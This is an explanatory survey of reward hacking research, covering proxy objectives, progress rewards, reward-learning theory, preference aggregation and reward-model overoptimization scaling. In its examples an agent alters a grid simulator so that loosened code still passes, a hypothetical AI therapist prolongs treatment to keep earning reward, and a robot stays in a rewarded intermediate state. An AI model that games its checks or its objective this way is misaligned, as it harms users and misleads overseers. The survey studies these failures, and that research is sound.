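In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a less strict standard. They call a proxy that correlates with the true objective under some reference policy hackable only if optimising it leaves people worse off than that policy did. By this standard, 3 ln x + ln y is not hackable for an owner who starts with two hours of cleaning, because full optimisation raises her utility from 2.77 to 2.93. By the stricter standard it is hackable, because its score keeps rising after her utility has peaked at 3.22. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to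 Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a theorem that rules out hacking in the less strict sense for its repaired proxy.

### Rewarding means as if they were ends

Designers often add rewards for progress to an objective because a system learns faster when it doesn't have to wait for the final result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for progress can do great harm.

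In the main example, a system moves between a waiting state worth 0, a preparatory state worth −1 and a goal with a large reward. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the system has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the waiting state at each step. From the preparatory state, it can either move to the goal or stay put. After reaching the goal, it returns to the waiting state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or 0.19 per step.

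Now the designer gives the preparatory state a reward of 1 instead of −1, because it leads to the goal. A full cycle earns 21 on this proxy, or 0.21 per step, but staying in the preparatory state earns 1 per step. The system stays there forever and never reaches the goal. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The paper describes the mistake as a mixture of reward and value, where a state's value includes the rewards the system can expect later. Apart from scaling, the proxy is (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward, V is the value and β is the degree of mixing. Any fixed β above zero produces the worst result if the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

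This mixture can come from human feedback as well as from designers. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or only want to stay healthy. Common reward-learning methods assume that people compare only the rewards they see in two short clips, but people often also think about what will happen next. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps while thinking ahead, the learned reward can equal the value plus a constant. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stayed at the top.

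Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI therapist that has learned to value the short exercises could keep repeating them, because a cured patient would leave and stop producing rewards. The provider would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then start repeating another intermediate step.

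The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding states are easy to stay in. However, they say their definition of mixing is probably too narrow for real systems. A help-desk chatbot could meet both conditions if it earned points each time a customer reported progress, because fixing the problem would end the conversation and the chatbot would stop earning points. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a possible improvement, which is to learn what people find rewarding separately from what they expect to happen later.

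### How much information a safe objective needs

A designer could try to prevent all these mistakes by specifying the objective in more detail. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a minimum for the detail required. In their model, the designer fixes an objective that scores only outcomes, not how the system brings them about. The system then learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

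They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but mostly harmless. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen objective might rearrange the whole world to satisfy it, which would usually be terrible. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two outcomes.

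To stay above the threshold, the objective must carry at least

I ≥ D/p

bits of information about what the designer really wants. Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, which is the average chance that a capable system could bring that outcome about if it tried. D compares the safety threshold a with a baseline b, which is roughly what a random objective would achieve:

D = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

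With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the objective must carry about 2.33 million bits. A person's choice between two answers gives at most one bit, so the designer would need at least that many choices.

The number grows because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. The paper explains this with a toy version, in which each outcome is randomly assigned to one of, say, a million groups, and the system later discovers that it can reach only one group. It picks the highest-scoring outcome in that group. Without guidance, this outcome would be safe only 1 per cent of the time. For it to be safe half the time, the objective needs an average of at least 2.33 bits for every group, although the system will use only one group's bits.

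2.33 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs. At an attainability of one in a trillion, the total would be 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that real cases could be far worse. For a coding agent, describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes, and the designer might need a plan covering millions or billions of outcomes.

In one example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored on reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid either trick after learning of it, but many others would remain.

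These large numbers depend heavily on the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences aren't like this, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. A second theorem relaxes the assumption, but only for the extreme case in which outcomes fall into known groups, every outcome in a group is equally good, and the value of one group reveals nothing about another. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of a whole group.

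Whether this helps depends on how attainability varies within a group. Suppose a group contains a million equally good outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 per cent, so the minimum drops from 2.33 million bits to 3.7 bits. If the outcomes are instead either all attainable or all unattainable, the minimum stays at 2.33 million bits. Marklund and colleagues assume this second case when they argue that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. Real cases probably fall in between, and the theorem doesn't determine where.

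The model also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to how good it is, and that the system finds the best policy for its objective. Developers usually stop training well before a system finds that policy, and a chatbot with fixed parameters isn't explicitly maximising a score while it talks to users. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such a system is safe.

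### Limited optimisation and later feedback

The same paper proves that a poor objective can still be useful if the system doesn't optimise it too hard. The system maximises λ times its expected score, minus a KL penalty for moving away from a harmless baseline policy. λ sets the optimisation pressure, much as 1/β does in chatbot training. For any limit on the number of bits the designer can provide, however small, there is an objective within that limit that does better than the baseline at some value of λ. This requires only that some harmless policies could turn out to be better than others.

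Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". The household robot with the poor objective is a simple case, since its owner still gains if she stops it at any point between two and eight hours of cleaning. But a designer can't learn from the theorem when to stop, and can't tell from the objective's own score either, because it keeps rising.

Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the highest-scoring options. If the robot chose at random from the 10% of possible schedules with the most cleaning, the owner's utility would average 1.25. That is below her starting point of 2.77, but she would avoid the unlimited loss. If the robot chose from the top 1%, the average would fall to −1.0.

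Limiting a system also limits the good it can do, so Marklund and colleagues suggest having the system learn people's preferences while it runs. The designer could give feedback after seeing what the system does, and the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or look for evidence in its surroundings of what people want. Their theorem doesn't apply to an objective that changes in these ways. They regard a fixed objective as clearly worse than one that keeps updating, but they have not proved when updating would prevent a catastrophe.

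Their toy version suggests why asking the designer might help. If the system first discovered which of the million groups it could reach and then asked about that group, it would need only a few bits of information to be safe half the time. This would work only if the designer understood the choices well enough to answer and the system asked before doing anything irreversible. Van Roy makes the same point with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. The story could have ended well if the genie had first asked whether he meant to include food.

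## The dispute over whether one reward number is enough

The household robot did harm because its objective left out cooking. But its owner's wishes were also described by a single number, ln x + ln y, and a robot that maximised that number would have served her perfectly. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers in the field disagree about whether a single reward number can always represent what someone wants.

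The dispute mixes three claims: that a single reward number can rank outcomes exactly as a person would, that someone can define that number, and that it stays correct when the person's wishes change. Someone can accept that such a number exists and still doubt that anyone will define it.

### The case for a single number

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known argument in the 1940s. Suppose the robot's owner prefers curry to pasta and pasta to soup. We give curry a utility of 1 and soup 0. To find pasta's utility, we ask her what chance of curry, with soup otherwise, would be as good as pasta for certain. If she says 70 per cent, pasta gets 0.7. She should then choose pasta over a coin toss between curry and soup, which is worth 0.5.

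Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that numbers like these fit all of a person's choices between gambles if and only if her preferences meet four conditions, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out:

- Completeness: she can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she prefers curry to pasta and pasta to soup, she prefers curry to soup.
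- Independence: if she prefers curry to pasta, she also prefers a coin toss between curry and soup to one between pasta and soup.
- Continuity: there is always a break-even chance, like the 70 per cent.

The theorem allows the number to depend on any considerations, combined in any way. Its conditions are also hard to give up. Someone who prefers curry to pasta, pasta to soup and soup to curry would pay a little for each swap, and could end up with the dish she started with and less money. Psychologists have shown that real people often break the conditions. In reply, Bowling and colleagues distinguish a person's goal from her behaviour in pursuing it.

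Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, make the bolder claim that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment would produce perception, language, social intelligence and perhaps every other ability we associate with intelligence. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty utensils, predict messes from conversation and encourage children to make fewer of them. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that mastered the board game Go with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

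This claim is about abilities, and Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar ones. One of their examples is a system that earns a point for each round pebble it collects and ends up developing new technology or founding a company to get more. In a reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note that this closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent system enslaves humanity to make paperclips. If rewarding pebble collection is enough to produce intelligence, a system's intelligence is no evidence that its reward is a good one.

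### Rewards that arrive step by step

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility assigns one number to a whole course of events. Reinforcement learning usually adds up small rewards, each of which depends only on what the system has just seen and done. Researchers call these Markov rewards, and they can express less than a utility over whole courses of events.

Suppose the owner can have soup or pasta on Monday and on Tuesday. She wants a different dish each night and doesn't mind which comes first. A Markov reward assigns a fixed score to each dish on each night. Together, the two varied menus contain the same dishes on the same nights as the two repetitive menus, so both pairs have the same total score. If each varied menu scores 10, the repetitive menus total 20, and at least one of them must score 10 or more. No such reward can rank both varied menus above both repetitive ones.

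In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use an example with the same structure, as well as the simple instruction to always move in the same direction. They give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tried it on random tasks in tiny environments, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward.

Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward can express a person's preferences exactly when they meet the four conditions and a fifth, which is roughly that past events don't change how the person ranks possible future ones. The owner's preferences break this fifth condition because she wants pasta on Tuesday only if she had soup on Monday. If preferences meet only the first four conditions, the change in utility at each step still works as a reward, but calculating it may require remembering everything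 that has happened so far. For the dinners, remembering Monday's dish is enough to calculate Tuesday's reward.

Attitudes to risk raise the same issue. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. A system that maximises average reward takes the gamble, which averages 5.5. A cautious person might judge each total by its square root and prefer the safe policy, which scores 2.24 against an average of 1.66 for the gamble. But a Markov reward can't take the square root of a total, because it doesn't depend on how much the system has earned so far. The paper proves that, under a mild assumption about how much later rewards count, no Markov reward reproduces any of the standard forms of risk aversion.

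Silver and colleagues list risk-averse goals among those a reward can represent. They also allow the environment that issues the reward to depend on everything that has happened, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

### What a weighted sum loses

In practice, the one number is usually a weighted sum, as in the formulas that rank social media feeds. Suppose software scores three chatbot replies from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for clarity. The first is accurate but incomprehensible (10, 0), the second is clear but completely wrong (0, 10), and the third is mediocre on both (4, 4) but is the only one a user would find useful.

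Suppose one reply scores 10 for accuracy and 0 for clarity, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If accuracy has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, their weighted scores are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third reply. A rule that picks the reply with the highest minimum score does select it, because its minimum is 4 and the others' is 0.

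Vamplew and colleagues describe this as a well-known limit of weighted sums. It affects only options that score below a mixture of the extremes, so a reply that scored (6, 6) would win with equal weights. When the options vary smoothly and each quality gets harder to improve, as with the robot's hours, suitable weights can often select any sensible compromise.

The example also doesn't show that one number is too few, because a system could maximise the worse of the two scores, which is itself one number. The usable reply rules out only a number made by adding the scores.

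The result depends on whether the system takes the worse score before or after averaging, though. If it can choose at random, a coin toss between the accurate reply and the clear one averages 5 on each score. A system that takes the worse of the two averages ranks the coin toss above the usable reply, even though the coin toss gives every user a useless answer. A system that takes the worse score of each reply before averaging gives the coin toss 0 and the usable reply 4.

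The rule based on averages also breaks independence. It scores the accurate reply and the clear reply 0 each, so by independence a coin toss between them should be no better than the clear reply alone, but the rule scores the coin toss 5.

### Priorities, thresholds and constraints

Skalse and Abate define four rules for combining separate rewards without adding them up. The table applies each rule, and a weighted sum for comparison, to the three replies.

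| Rule | How it ranks the replies | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | By 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × clarity | (10, 0) |
| Worse score | By the lower of the two scores | (4, 4) |
| Priority order | By accuracy, using clarity only to break ties | (10, 0) |
| Thresholds | By how many of the two scores are at least 3 | (4, 4) |
| Constraint | By clarity, among replies with accuracy of at least 3 | (4, 4) |

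Each alternative also gives odd results. The worse-score rule ranks (4, 4) above (3.9, 10), and its rankings depend on both scores using the same scale. A strict priority order ranks (10, 0) above (9.9, 10), so clarity rarely matters unless ties are common, as they were among the tweets in the Twitter study. The threshold rule ranks (3, 3) and (9, 9) equally. A constraint, like a guardrail in an A/B test, rejects (2.9, 10) and accepts (3, 0).

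Skalse and Abate apply these rules to a policy's average total on each reward. They prove that a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule does only if that rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, none of their four rules does.

The result depends on wanting the reward to capture the whole ranking of policies. A designer who knows exactly what the system should do in each situation can reward it for doing that, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge and Silver and colleagues also say. Skalse and Abate ask for the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to choose well between imperfect ones. They add that designers can use specialised methods to train systems directly on many of these rules.

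Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on averages also conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Suppose a help desk may receive at most 5 complaints a day on average. A careful policy closes 40 tickets a day and draws 5 complaints, while a hasty one closes 100 and draws 9, so only the careful policy is allowed. Now suppose the desk instead follows a very cautious policy on half of all days, which closes 20 tickets and draws 1 complaint. If it uses the careful policy on the other days, it averages 30 tickets and 3 complaints. If it uses the hasty policy on those days, it averages 60 tickets and 5 complaints, which is allowed and closes twice as many tickets. Mixing the same policy into both options has reversed the preference, which violates the independence condition.

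A manager with a fixed allowance of complaints might not find this strange. Strict priorities are harder to defend. If safety comes strictly before tidiness, no amount of tidying can make up for even a one-in-a-billion rise in the chance of an injury. Continuity fails because there is no break-even chance. Hardly anyone lives this way, since people accept the small risk of a crash when they drive across town for a better dinner.

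*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two outcomes. Designers who use a reward rely on this assumption when they measure all outcomes on a common scale. But a judge who can't decide between a just sentence and a merciful one may not think they are equally good. If she did, making one slightly better should be enough for her to choose it, and often it wouldn't be. The paper recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals.

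### Writing the number down and keeping it correct

Even when a suitable reward number exists, finding it can be practically impossible. Thirty yes-or-no concerns can combine in over a billion ways, and an owner's utility function could assign a different value to each combination. A weighted sum needs only 30 weights, but it assumes that each concern counts the same regardless of the others. That assumption fails when a reply is clear but wrong, because its clarity is then worthless.

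Vamplew and colleagues make a similar point about Silver and colleagues' squirrel. We can describe a squirrel as maximising its survival, but this doesn't help anyone build a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel. Vamplew's group thinks designers will usually find it easier to specify several rewards than one. For a self-driving car, engineers could measure travel time, energy use and expected harm separately, and leave the trade-off to people with the authority to make it.

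The right reward can also depend on where the system operates. Skalse and Abate give the example of instructing a robot to always be able to return to its starting point. A designer who knows the building completely could list every place with no way back and penalise the robot for entering any of them. But no single reward expresses the instruction in every building, even though its wording can stay the same.

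A single reward number can also make it harder to adapt when preferences change. Suppose a help-desk chatbot has two styles of reply. One earns 5 points for accuracy and 2 for speed, and the other earns 3 and 4, so both total 7. If customers start to care twice as much about speed, the totals become 9 and 11. A system that kept the scores separate can switch to the second style at once, but one that recorded only the totals can't tell which style customers now prefer until it collects new feedback.

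Vamplew and colleagues regard this as a major advantage of separate rewards. They propose a cycle in which a system learns good policies for many possible trade-offs, an overseer chooses one, and people review the results and adjust the choice. Separate scores make revision easier, but they don't help if customers start to care about courtesy and nobody has measured it.

The same authors argue from biology that no single objective could drive an animal, partly because it values water more when it is thirsty. This argument is less convincing, because a fixed utility function can also value something more when it is scarce. The robot's owner values an extra hour of cooking more when she has had little of it, even though her preferences are still described by ln x + ln y.

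*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) proposes that an AI system first work out which objectives apply to a request, which of them are firm constraints and whose interests count. The system would then choose among actions that include asking a question, refusing or passing the matter to a person. In their view, a helpful answer shouldn't make a privacy violation acceptable.

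They don't reject single scores but suggest how to test whether one is good enough for a task. The score should rank actions much as human judges would, rarely lead to a broken constraint, and perform nearly as well under stress tests. Developers would have to choose the pass marks.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that fixed weights can fail when the right choice depends on context. Suppose a chatbot scores reading out a delivery address at 9 for helpfulness and 2 for privacy, and asking for identification at 4 for helpfulness and 8 for privacy. It should read out the address if the customer has already logged in, and ask for identification otherwise. No fixed weights can produce both choices from the same scores. Neither can a priority order or a worse-score rule, because any rule that uses only those scores has the same inputs in both situations. The failure therefore comes from missing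 information rather than from adding the scores. Zhou and colleagues accept that a single score can work if it accounts for facts like the login.

### One reward for many users

So far, the reward number has represented one person's wishes, but a chatbot's reward model usually learns from many people at once. Suppose 60 per cent of users slightly prefer answer A, valuing it at 1 and answer B at 0. The other 40 per cent strongly prefer B, valuing it at 5 and A at 0. If everyone picks their favourite, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.6 and B's is 2.0.

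In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what a reward model learns when people differ in ways the data don't record. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, American government grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which is slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the money.

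Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. With only two answers, the one the majority prefers ranks higher.

If users instead rated each answer with a number and the model learned to predict the ratings, it would learn the averages, 0.6 and 2.0. This works only if one person's 5 means the same as another's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't establish that, because it leaves the unit of each person's utility open. Multiplying the majority's numbers by 10 would describe their choices just as well, but A would then win by 6 to 2.

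The economist John Harsanyi proved a related theorem in 1955, which Skalse and Abate extend to reinforcement learning. If each person and the group as a whole have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. This is a strong argument for adding utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights. Some people reject the conclusion because a sum treats giving a concert ticket to one of two equally keen fans as no worse than tossing a coin for it.

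### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't rule out

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow, another economist, proved that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of these requirements: the collective ranking is consistent whatever the individual rankings are, it puts one option above another when everyone does, no single person always gets their way, and the collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

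The Borda count fails the last requirement. Suppose the data include a third answer, C. The majority ranks the answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and 60 per cent with C. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and 100 per cent with C, for an average of 70 per cent. B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

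This gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, a danger Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out. If the majority pretends to rank C above B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and A wins with 60 per cent.

Arrow's theorem covers only methods that combine rankings of three or more options, so it doesn't show that preferences can never be combined sensibly, though people sometimes read it that way. With two options, majority voting meets all the theorem's requirements. The theorem doesn't apply to averages of ratings either, if people give them honestly and on a common scale. It also isn't a reason to prefer many numbers to one, because a company that keeps each group's preferences separate still has to decide which answer to show.

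### How much users can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how badly a training method can do, which Arrow's theorem does not. They define a method's distortion as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to what the method achieves in the worst case.

They assume that people sometimes pick the answer they like less, and do so more often when the difference is small, so the frequency of these choices carries information about how strongly people feel. If the chance that someone picks the answer they prefer is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference in utility, the majority in the example picks A 73 per cent of the time and the minority picks B over 99 per cent of the time. A then wins only 44 per cent of all comparisons, so B comes out ahead, as it should. If people were more consistent, and the chance were 1/(1 + e⁻²ᵈ), A would win 53 per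 cent and the strength of the minority's preference would no longer decide the result.

Gölz and colleagues measure consistency by a number β, which is 5 in the first of these cases and 10 in the second once utilities run from 0 to 1. When each user makes only one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2. At a β of 10, users could therefore get as little as a fifth of the best possible average utility.

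For standard training, the worst-case distortion is at least about β, or twice as bad. Adding the usual limit on how far a chatbot may move from its starting model can make the distortion grow exponentially with β, or remove any bound, depending on how the developers choose the pairs of answers. An alternative called Nash learning searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, and it keeps the distortion near β/2 even with the limit. It doesn't fix the example, since with two answers it also favors whichever wins more comparisons. These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller.

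Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, so that disagreement shows up as a wide range. When they tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict between the two standards. Marking down answers with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to favour replies that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions.

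Some of the loss comes from giving everyone the same answer. If the chatbot could tell the two groups apart and give each its favourite, average utility would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, higher than with either answer alone. To do this, the college adviser might only need to ask each student whether they worry about paying for college.

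## Language models trained against one scorer and against several

According to theory, optimising an imperfect score can eventually do harm, but a company training a chatbot needs to know when the harm begins. Measuring this directly is expensive because people would have to judge the chatbot's answers again at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the first systematic measurement, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a model instead of people to judge the answers.

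The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, much as a company would train one on human choices. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against one of the proxies and recorded the scores from both models. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

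Two formulas fit the gold score, the first for best-of-n sampling and the second for reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − βd)

R = d(α − β ln d).

R is the average gold score, with the starting model's score set to zero. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised answers and the starting model's. α measures how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Each method has its own α and β.

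Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score is 0.64 for the best of 4 answers, peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 147, and falls to 0.66 for the best of 60,000. In general, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. But KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves a model much further for the same improvement. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach a KL of about 10 with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Reaching the same KL with best-of-n sampling takes about 60,000 answers.

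### What moves the peak

As the reward models grew larger, β fell smoothly and, in reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The trend was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in size brought a similar improvement.

More data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the larger reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while training on four times as many new comparisons raised it substantially. The researchers found no formula for the effect of data as neat as the one for size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out this gap.

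Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of chatbot. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller one's. The KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They also calculated the effect of collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model several times during reinforcement learning. Covering the distance d in k equal rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold score. With α at 1 and β at 0.4, a single reinforcement learning run peaks at about 1.8, and covering the same distance in four rounds would raise this to about 4.3. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the total distance is the sum of the distances covered in each round. It still gives a reason to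 expect that replacing the scorer during training could help a good deal.

The gold model was also imperfect. One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from the source of its labels, but not how much those labels differ from what people want.

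Human data show a similar pattern. Lambert describes an earlier experiment in which researchers divided a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer raised the chatbot's score on the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's choices as the gold standard, the reinforcement learning formula and a formula of the best-of-n type both fitted well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

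### Five scorers instead of one

Combining several reward models might cancel out the chance errors of any one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using ensembles of five reward models trained on the same data but with different random starting values and data order. A larger model again supplied the gold labels. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels, because people judging real answers often disagree.

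They combined the five scores in three ways. If the scorers give one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give a second answer 1.8, the plain average ranks the first answer higher, by 2 to 1.8. A worst-case rule uses only the lowest score, so it ranks the second higher, by 1.8 to 1. The third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of one half, the first answer drops to 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 and the second stays at 1.8, so the second again ranks higher.

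In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones, compared with the average single scorer. Overoptimisation did not occur with the two cautious rules, but it did with the plain average when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single scorer needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

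Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They used human comparisons and studied how the scorers came to differ. Developers usually make a reward model by pretraining a language model on a large body of text and then adjusting it using comparisons. The researchers pretrained five language models and adjusted each one in five separate runs, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. These were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, but their scores differed much more on the answers that optimisation produced, especially between models from different pretraining runs.

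In one test, the researchers used best-of-n sampling to summarise Reddit posts. A larger reward model then compared the results with the starting model's summaries. The summaries chosen by a single scorer won 85.3 per cent of the time. Five scorers from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3 per cent, and five from different runs raised it to 90 per cent. The method of combining the scores made little difference.

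Coste and colleagues had used the weaker kind of ensemble, in which the scorers share a pretraining run, so the artificial labels probably explain some of their better results. With human labels, Eisenstein and colleagues still saw quality fall in some reinforcement learning runs, though least often with separately pretrained scorers. They also found habits that no ensemble prevented, because every scorer in the ensemble rewarded them. About 8 per cent of the answers in the data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after training about half of the assistant's answers were. Summaries from models trained for general quality doubled in length. Those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because fewer details leave less room for error.

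### Why extra scorers stop helping

Suppose each scorer's error has variance σ², and any two scorers' errors have correlation ρ. The error in the average of n scores then has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Each scorer's error behaves as if it had a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging the scores shrinks only the private part. The table gives the share of a single scorer's error variance that remains after averaging.

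| Number of scorers | No correlation | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| No limit | 0% | 20% | 50% |

If scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four scorers leaves 62.5 per cent of the error variance of one, and adding more scorers can't reduce it below half. When a single scorer's error varies as much as true quality, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better. If the same 2-point lead came from the average of four independent scorers, the expected gain would be 1.6 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 1.23 points for four scorers and 1.33 for an unlimited number.

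Penalising disagreement between scorers doesn't remove the error they share either. If all five scorers overrate lists by 2 points, that error adds nothing to the variance between their scores, so it adds no penalty. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about ensembles in general. Optimisation makes the problem worse, because it favours answers that every scorer overrates.

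Recent studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine carried about as much information as two independent judges. Adding judges beyond five helped little, and the panel did not clearly beat its best member. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. This matches a correlation of about 0.2 in the table, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about five independent ones.

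Using different kinds of judges reduces shared errors somewhat. In the second study, two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. But changing the model family or the instructions did not eliminate the shared errors.

A judge can also share errors with the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. They often overrated models from their own provider the most. A company that uses one of its own models to score another may therefore miss the mistakes both make.

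### Holding each scorer at its useful level

The scorers described so far are all meant to measure the same thing, but developers also combine scorers for different qualities, such as safety and helpfulness, usually in a weighted sum. Each scorer may stop being a useful guide at a different point, so the best weights depend on how long training lasts. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) proposed setting a target for each score and no longer pushing the score up once it reaches that target.

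Researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One scorer compared the wording of each reply with a reference reply. The other checked whether both replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. When the researchers trained on either score alone, a separate measure of quality rose and then fell. They call the score at which quality peaked a proxy point. The best combination of the two scores differed from the two separate proxy points, which suggests that developers can't find each scorer's limit by testing it alone.

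In constrained training, software adjusts the weight on each score during training. If the target for a score is 0.5, its weight rises while the score is at 0.4 and starts to fall if the score reaches 0.6. In one version, the weight can become negative, so training pushes the score back down. In another, the target is only a minimum and the weight stops at zero, so the score can drift upwards as a side effect of training on the other scorer. In both, the main goal is to stay close to the starting model.

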